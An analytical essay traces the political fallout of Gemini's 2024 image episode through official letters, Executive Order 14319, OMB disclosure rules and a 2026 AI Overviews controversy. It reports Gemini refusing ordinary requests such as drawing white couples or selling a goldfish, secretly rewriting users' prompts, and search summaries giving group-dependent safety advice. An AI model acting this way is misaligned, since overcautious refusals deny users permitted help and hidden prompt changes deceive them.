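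Nobody can say which reading persuaded the public, because no pollster seems to have asked people why they thought Gemini produced those images. Headlines and academic analyses of the coverage show only what editors emphasised, so claims that one explanation won are based on impressions. The record in American politics is clearer because officials wrote down what they believed.

### Letters to Google

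Platformer predicted on 22 February 2024 that the subject would come up in Congress. The first official demand came six days later from the state of Montana, when Attorney General Austin Knudsen sent Google a letter with 15 questions and gave it a month to answer (Montana Department of Justice, 2024).

Knudsen's legal theory depended on intent. Google had told consumers that it would strive to offer "high-quality and accurate information". He argued that this promise could be deceptive under Montana's consumer law if Google had deliberately built in inaccuracies that suited its politics. Google did warn users that Gemini might make mistakes, but Knudsen thought the warning didn't cover deliberate inaccuracies. He added that Google might have created a hostile workplace if it had made its staff build a system that discriminates by race.

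Some of his questions were excellent. He asked whether Gemini inserted extra terms into users' requests and, if so, how Google informed those users. He asked whether Google had measured any bias before it decided to alter requests, who had made each design choice, and whether system-level code blocked pictures of some races. He also wanted internal messages, including any from whistleblowers. Full answers would help considerably to show whether Google had intended the results.

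His account of the cause was much weaker. Knudsen suggested that Google had given in to pressure from the Biden administration and China. To support the claim about the administration, he wrote that Vice President Kamala Harris met Google's chief executive in May 2023 and that the White House "then" issued its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which listed groups that developers should protect. But the White House had published the blueprint in October 2022, seven months before the meeting. To support the claim about China, he pointed out that Gemini wouldn't discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre. But Gemini also refused to help sell a goldfish, so general caution is a simpler explanation.

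Jim Jordan, the Republican chairman of the House Judiciary Committee, also suspected the White House. On 2 March, he demanded Alphabet's documents on how it had created, trained and deployed Gemini (House Judiciary Committee, 2024). His committee was already investigating whether the executive branch had pressed technology companies to censor Americans, and he treated the request as part of a subpoena from February 2023.

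On 3 June, three Republican senators, Cynthia Lummis, Mike Lee and J. D. Vance, sent Pichai a fairly restrained letter (Office of Senator Lummis, 2024). They acknowledged that it is hard to build systems that always reflect the truth and thanked Google for acting quickly on the images, but complained that it had said nothing in public about Gemini's text answers. They asked whether Google had known of the problems before release and, if not, why it had failed to find them. They also asked what a simple, useful disclosure about its models would look like.

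The press release for the same letter, *Lummis, Lee and Vance Demand Answers from Google Over Woke Gemini AI* (2024), is much less careful. In the letter, the senators had asked Google whether it knew about the problem, but in the press release Lummis' office stated that Gemini's outputs "intentionally disregard" historical facts to fit "woke ideology".

### Vance's speech in Paris

In February 2025 Vance, by then vice president, brought up the episode at the AI Action Summit in Paris. The third of his four main points was that AI "must remain free from ideological bias" and that American AI must not become a tool for censorship, according to Roll Call's transcript of the speech, *Remarks* (2025).

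Vance used historical pictures as his example, though he did not name Google. In a passage that Mannes quotes in *The Veep Speaks AI, but to whom?*, he recalled "AI image generators trying to tell us that George Washington was black" and that American soldiers in the First World War were women. He called this ridiculous and said people now laugh at it, but that the lesson was serious.

Mannes doubted that the perfectly neutral AI Vance described could exist, and questioned whether Vance really wanted one. The first doubt is well founded for open-ended image requests such as "a lawyer", but less so for requests for George Washington, because a model can depict him accurately without taking a position on representation.

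Vance dismissed AI safety in the same speech. He said he had come to discuss "AI opportunity" instead, and that nobody would win the future of AI by "hand-wringing about safety", as The Washington Times (2025) reported. He argued that restrictions would protect established companies from competition and hold back a promising technology. He objected to ideological bias separately, as a threat to free speech, and didn't claim that either safety or bias was a form of the other.

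### Executive Order 14319

The conservative reading became federal policy on 23 July 2025, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025). The order's first example is "one major AI model" that changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings. The order doesn't name Google or Gemini, but this description almost certainly refers to Gemini.

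Trump also wrote that the model did this because its developer had "trained [it] to prioritize DEI requirements at the cost of accuracy". Part of this is well supported, since Google admitted that it had tuned Gemini to show a range of people. The rest implies that Google weighed diversity against accuracy and chose diversity, but the available evidence fits better with a rule in which accuracy was not a factor.

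The order's second example is "another" model that refused to make pictures celebrating the achievements of white people but made them for other races. Fox Business had reported nearly the same behaviour from Gemini. Meta's and Microsoft's chatbots had also failed parts of such tests, so Trump may have meant one of those. If he meant Gemini, the order describes two faults of one product as if they came from two different products.

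The order sets two conditions, called the Unbiased AI Principles, for language models that federal agencies buy. Under "truth-seeking", a model must answer factual questions truthfully and "prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity". Under "ideological neutrality", it must not manipulate its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI". Developers also must not intentionally build partisan judgements into its outputs unless the user asked for the judgements or can readily see them.

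Applied to Gemini as it was in February 2024, the principles give less obvious results than the order's rhetoric suggests:

- The picture of a Black senator in 1850 seems to fail the test of historical accuracy. But the truth-seeking rule covers requests for "factual information or analysis", and a request for a picture may not count as one.
- The hidden instruction to vary ethnicities probably fails the neutrality test, because Google wrote it deliberately and users couldn't see it. If Google had displayed it, the exception might have applied.
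- The refusals to draw white couples would break the neutrality rule's ban on built-in judgements only if someone at Google had intended them. If they were a side effect of training, that part of the rule wouldn't reach them.

The legal test therefore turns on the question that outsiders have been unable to answer.

The order binds agencies only when they buy large language models, which it defines as models that generate "natural-language responses to user prompts". It leaves decisions about when agencies should apply its principles to other kinds of AI to later guidance. Its lead example was an image generator, and Imagen 2 was not a language model, so the order arguably wouldn't have covered that product. One could reply that a language model probably rewrote the requests and that the trouble started there. But the rewriter sent its text to another model instead of answering the user,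 so even that reply stretches the definition.

The neutrality rule is also hard to apply to default bias. Trump's order defines DEI to include the "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs". Stable Diffusion's pictures of software developers were almost entirely white, and a company that corrected this would be manipulating racial representation to make the pictures more accurate. The order's first principle seems to support that correction, but its definition of DEI seems to count against it.

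### What vendors must disclose

The order's remedies are milder than its language. Trump called DEI "an existential threat to reliable AI", but wrote that the government should be hesitant to regulate AI in the private market. He told officials to let vendors meet the neutrality rule by being open about ideological judgements, for example by disclosing a model's system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives it. A vendor that breaks its contract gets a reasonable period to fix the problem. If the agency then ends the contract, the vendor pays to remove the model.

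The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies, issued the details on 11 December 2025, three weeks after the order's deadline, in memo M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). OMB director Russell Vought, who signed the memo, toned down the politics and restated the neutrality principle without the words "such as DEI". Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025) noted that "woke" appears only in the title of Trump's order, and that the memo reads more like ordinary rules for high-risk contracts. David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, had earlier said that the order was mainly aimed at DEI.

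Vought separated the disclosures that agencies must always request from those they may also request, depending on how they plan to use the model. The table lists the main items, with an estimate of what each might have revealed about Gemini in February 2024.

| Disclosure | When agencies request it | What it might have revealed about Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable use policy | Always | Google's rules for users, but not its changes to their requests |
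| Model, system or data card | Always | A summary of training, known risks and test scores, as Google chose to present them |
| Guides for users | Always | Probably nothing relevant |
| A way to report outputs that break the principles | Always | Complaints about popes and senators, after the purchase |
| System prompts | If the agency wants more | The hidden instruction about ethnicity |
| Types of output that filters restrict | If the agency wants more | Refusals to draw white couples, if a filter caused them |
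| Use of red-teaming to guard against bias | If the agency wants more | Whether testers had tried historical requests |
| Results of bias tests, such as paired political prompts | If the agency wants more | Unequal treatment, if the pairs included race |

The most useful items for a case like Gemini's are all optional, so an agency could buy a chatbot with similar hidden instructions and receive every required document without learning about those instructions. The scheme is even looser for image tools, because Vought told agencies to use it as a guide "where practicable".

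Mitchell's old team at Google developed the model card, one of the documents the policy requires. Trump's anti-DEI policy therefore relies on a tool from the field that his supporters blamed for Gemini's pictures.

People who disagreed on most other points had asked for disclosure in 2024. Mowshowitz proposed, half in jest, that large companies be required to publish their custom instructions, prompt engineering and filters, and that developers in exchange agree not to release the weights of very powerful models. Platformer urged companies to be open about their models' biases and limitations. Knudsen demanded to know how Google told users about added terms, and Mitchell raised the idea of disclosure rules with the Senate.

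The memo provides only part of this. Vendors give the information to the agency that buys the model, but the memo doesn't require anyone to publish it. Federal officials may therefore learn a chatbot's hidden instructions without the public being able to see them. This matters because Gemini's pictures went to the public and outsiders found the fault.

The memo exempts national security systems, though Vought encouraged agencies to apply it to those systems too. Kraus (2025) noted in a Lawfare summary, *OMB Releases Guidance on Trump’s ‘Woke AI’ Executive Order*, that the memo expires after two years. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to change their purchasing rules.

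Vought promised sample contract terms from the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for much of the government. The agency drafted a clause in 2026, and the software industry objected to it. Vought had already noted that any such clause would be difficult because agencies often buy AI through resellers or inside other software, and those sellers can pass on only what the developer is willing to tell them.

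The Pentagon issued guidance on 20 October 2026, seven months after the March deadline. According to *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026), the Pentagon's contracting chief, John Tenaglia, told the armed services that they must comply with the White House's directives and gave them three templates. The office that needs the AI uses the first to select how much transparency to require. The second lists the documents bidders must provide, and the third supplies wording for the contract. Staff can adapt all three to the purpose and risk of each purchase.

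Fifteen months after Trump's order, officials were mostly working out which documents to ask for. Requesting documents may be a sensible way to buy software, but it does not show that vendors' models have become more accurate or more neutral. Vought's memo sets no minimum standard for either.

### Was AI safety discredited as "woke"?

Mowshowitz had feared a different political outcome, in which opponents would dismiss every restriction on AI as "woke", including those against the worst dangers. A week before Knudsen's letter, he wrote that he had seen this mistake only once and thought AI had been lucky to escape a partisan divide.

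The clearest test came in 2026, when the Defense Department wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and called it a "radical left, woke company". The department also moved to label Anthropic a risk to the military's supply chain. Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a related designation.

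Anthropic's two exceptions were limits on surveillance and weapons, and had nothing to do with race, history or diversity. The president had called these limits "woke", which is very close to what Mowshowitz predicted.

Whether Gemini caused this is much less clear. The dispute was about whether a supplier may restrict what the military does with its product, and the department would probably have resisted such limits even if Google had never released an image generator. "Woke" was also a common insult in American politics long before 2024. Gemini gave the administration a memorable example of biased AI, which may have made the label easier to apply to an AI company, but nobody has shown that it changed the decision.

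Other evidence fits the fear less well. In Paris, Vance argued against safety rules on economic grounds. Vought asks in his memo about red-teaming, system cards and safety filters, so a policy against "woke" AI still uses some of the methods that safety researchers rely on. The government wants these methods to detect political bias, but a department that learns to read system cards for that purpose can also use them to look for other dangers.

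Trust in AI companies has also become partisan. Republicans were significantly more likely than Democrats to trust most of them, according to a report by Axios (2026) on an annual survey of company reputations. OpenAI's score was one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. If the Gemini affair made conservatives distrust the whole industry, the effect doesn't seem to have lasted. Axios dates the shift to the two years in which the White House changed hands, and that change is probably a better explanation than Gemini's images.

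### Google's answers in August 2026

In August 2026, two and a half years after the Gemini images, Google faced a very similar argument about AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries at the top of its search results. Users who typed that they were alone with a member of some group got different answers depending on the group.

On 20 August, Tangermann and Christian (2026) described their own tests of Google's AI search summaries in *Google AI Giving Staggeringly Racist "Advice" About Being Alone With Certain Groups*, written for the technology site Futurism. When they searched for "I'm alone with an African", the summary advised anyone who felt unsafe to lock the door, move somewhere safe and call the emergency services, but added that being alone with someone is a concern only if the user feels threatened. They got similar advice about people from India and many other countries, and called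 the answers racist.

On the same day, the conservative site HotAir published the opposite complaint. *Is Google Gemini Racist, Anti-Racist or Just Dumb?* (Sexton, 2026) collected videos and screenshots in which the safety warning appeared for "a white person", while "a black person" produced a different response. Users had found a similar contrast between Christians and Jews. Sexton linked this to Gemini's past "woke" answers.

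The story spread beyond the United States. The headline in Madhyamam (2026), a newspaper in the Indian language Malayalam, contrasted a warning to call the police about an Indian man with reassurance about a British one.

Sexton tentatively suggested that Google might have had one safeguard against bigotry and another for people in danger, with the first taking priority. A mention of any race except white would then produce a message about prejudice, while "a white person" would produce the advice on safety. This explanation fits the screenshots he had but not Futurism's results, because "an African" and "an Indian" should also have triggered the safeguard against bigotry.

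A small change to his idea, also a guess, would explain both sets of results. "I am alone with" sounds like the start of a call for help, so the system may have offered safety advice by default. Google may then have added exceptions for some phrases, such as "a black person", and missed others, such as "an African". That would be a rule applied without regard to context and then patched unevenly, much like Gemini's rule in 2024.

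The timing may also explain why the two sides saw such different results. When Sexton tried the queries on the afternoon of 20 August, the answers about white people and Christians had already changed. That night the search researcher Bhaskar Mitra still got an Islamophobic answer about being alone with a Muslim. He then tried "christian" and "hindu" and got nothing comparable (Mitra, 2026, *Reflections on Google’s AI Overview for “am alone with a muslim” query*). If Google had corrected the answer about Christians a few hours earlier, he was testing a partly repaired system. Users could have found Google biased against Christians on Wednesday and against Muslims on Thursday night.

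Mitra himself was careful about this, noting that other users had reported harmful answers about other religions and identities, and that search results almost certainly vary by place, time and user. Google might also pick at random among several possible answers, so repeating a search could give different results.

Google corrected the answers within days, according to Fraga (2026), in *Google corrige busca com IA após respostas associarem muçulmanos e nacionalidades*. Finding out which group the system had treated worse would have required running the same sentence for every group many times, from the same place and within the same hour. Sexton, Mitra and the Futurism reporters each tried a handful of searches while the answers were changing.
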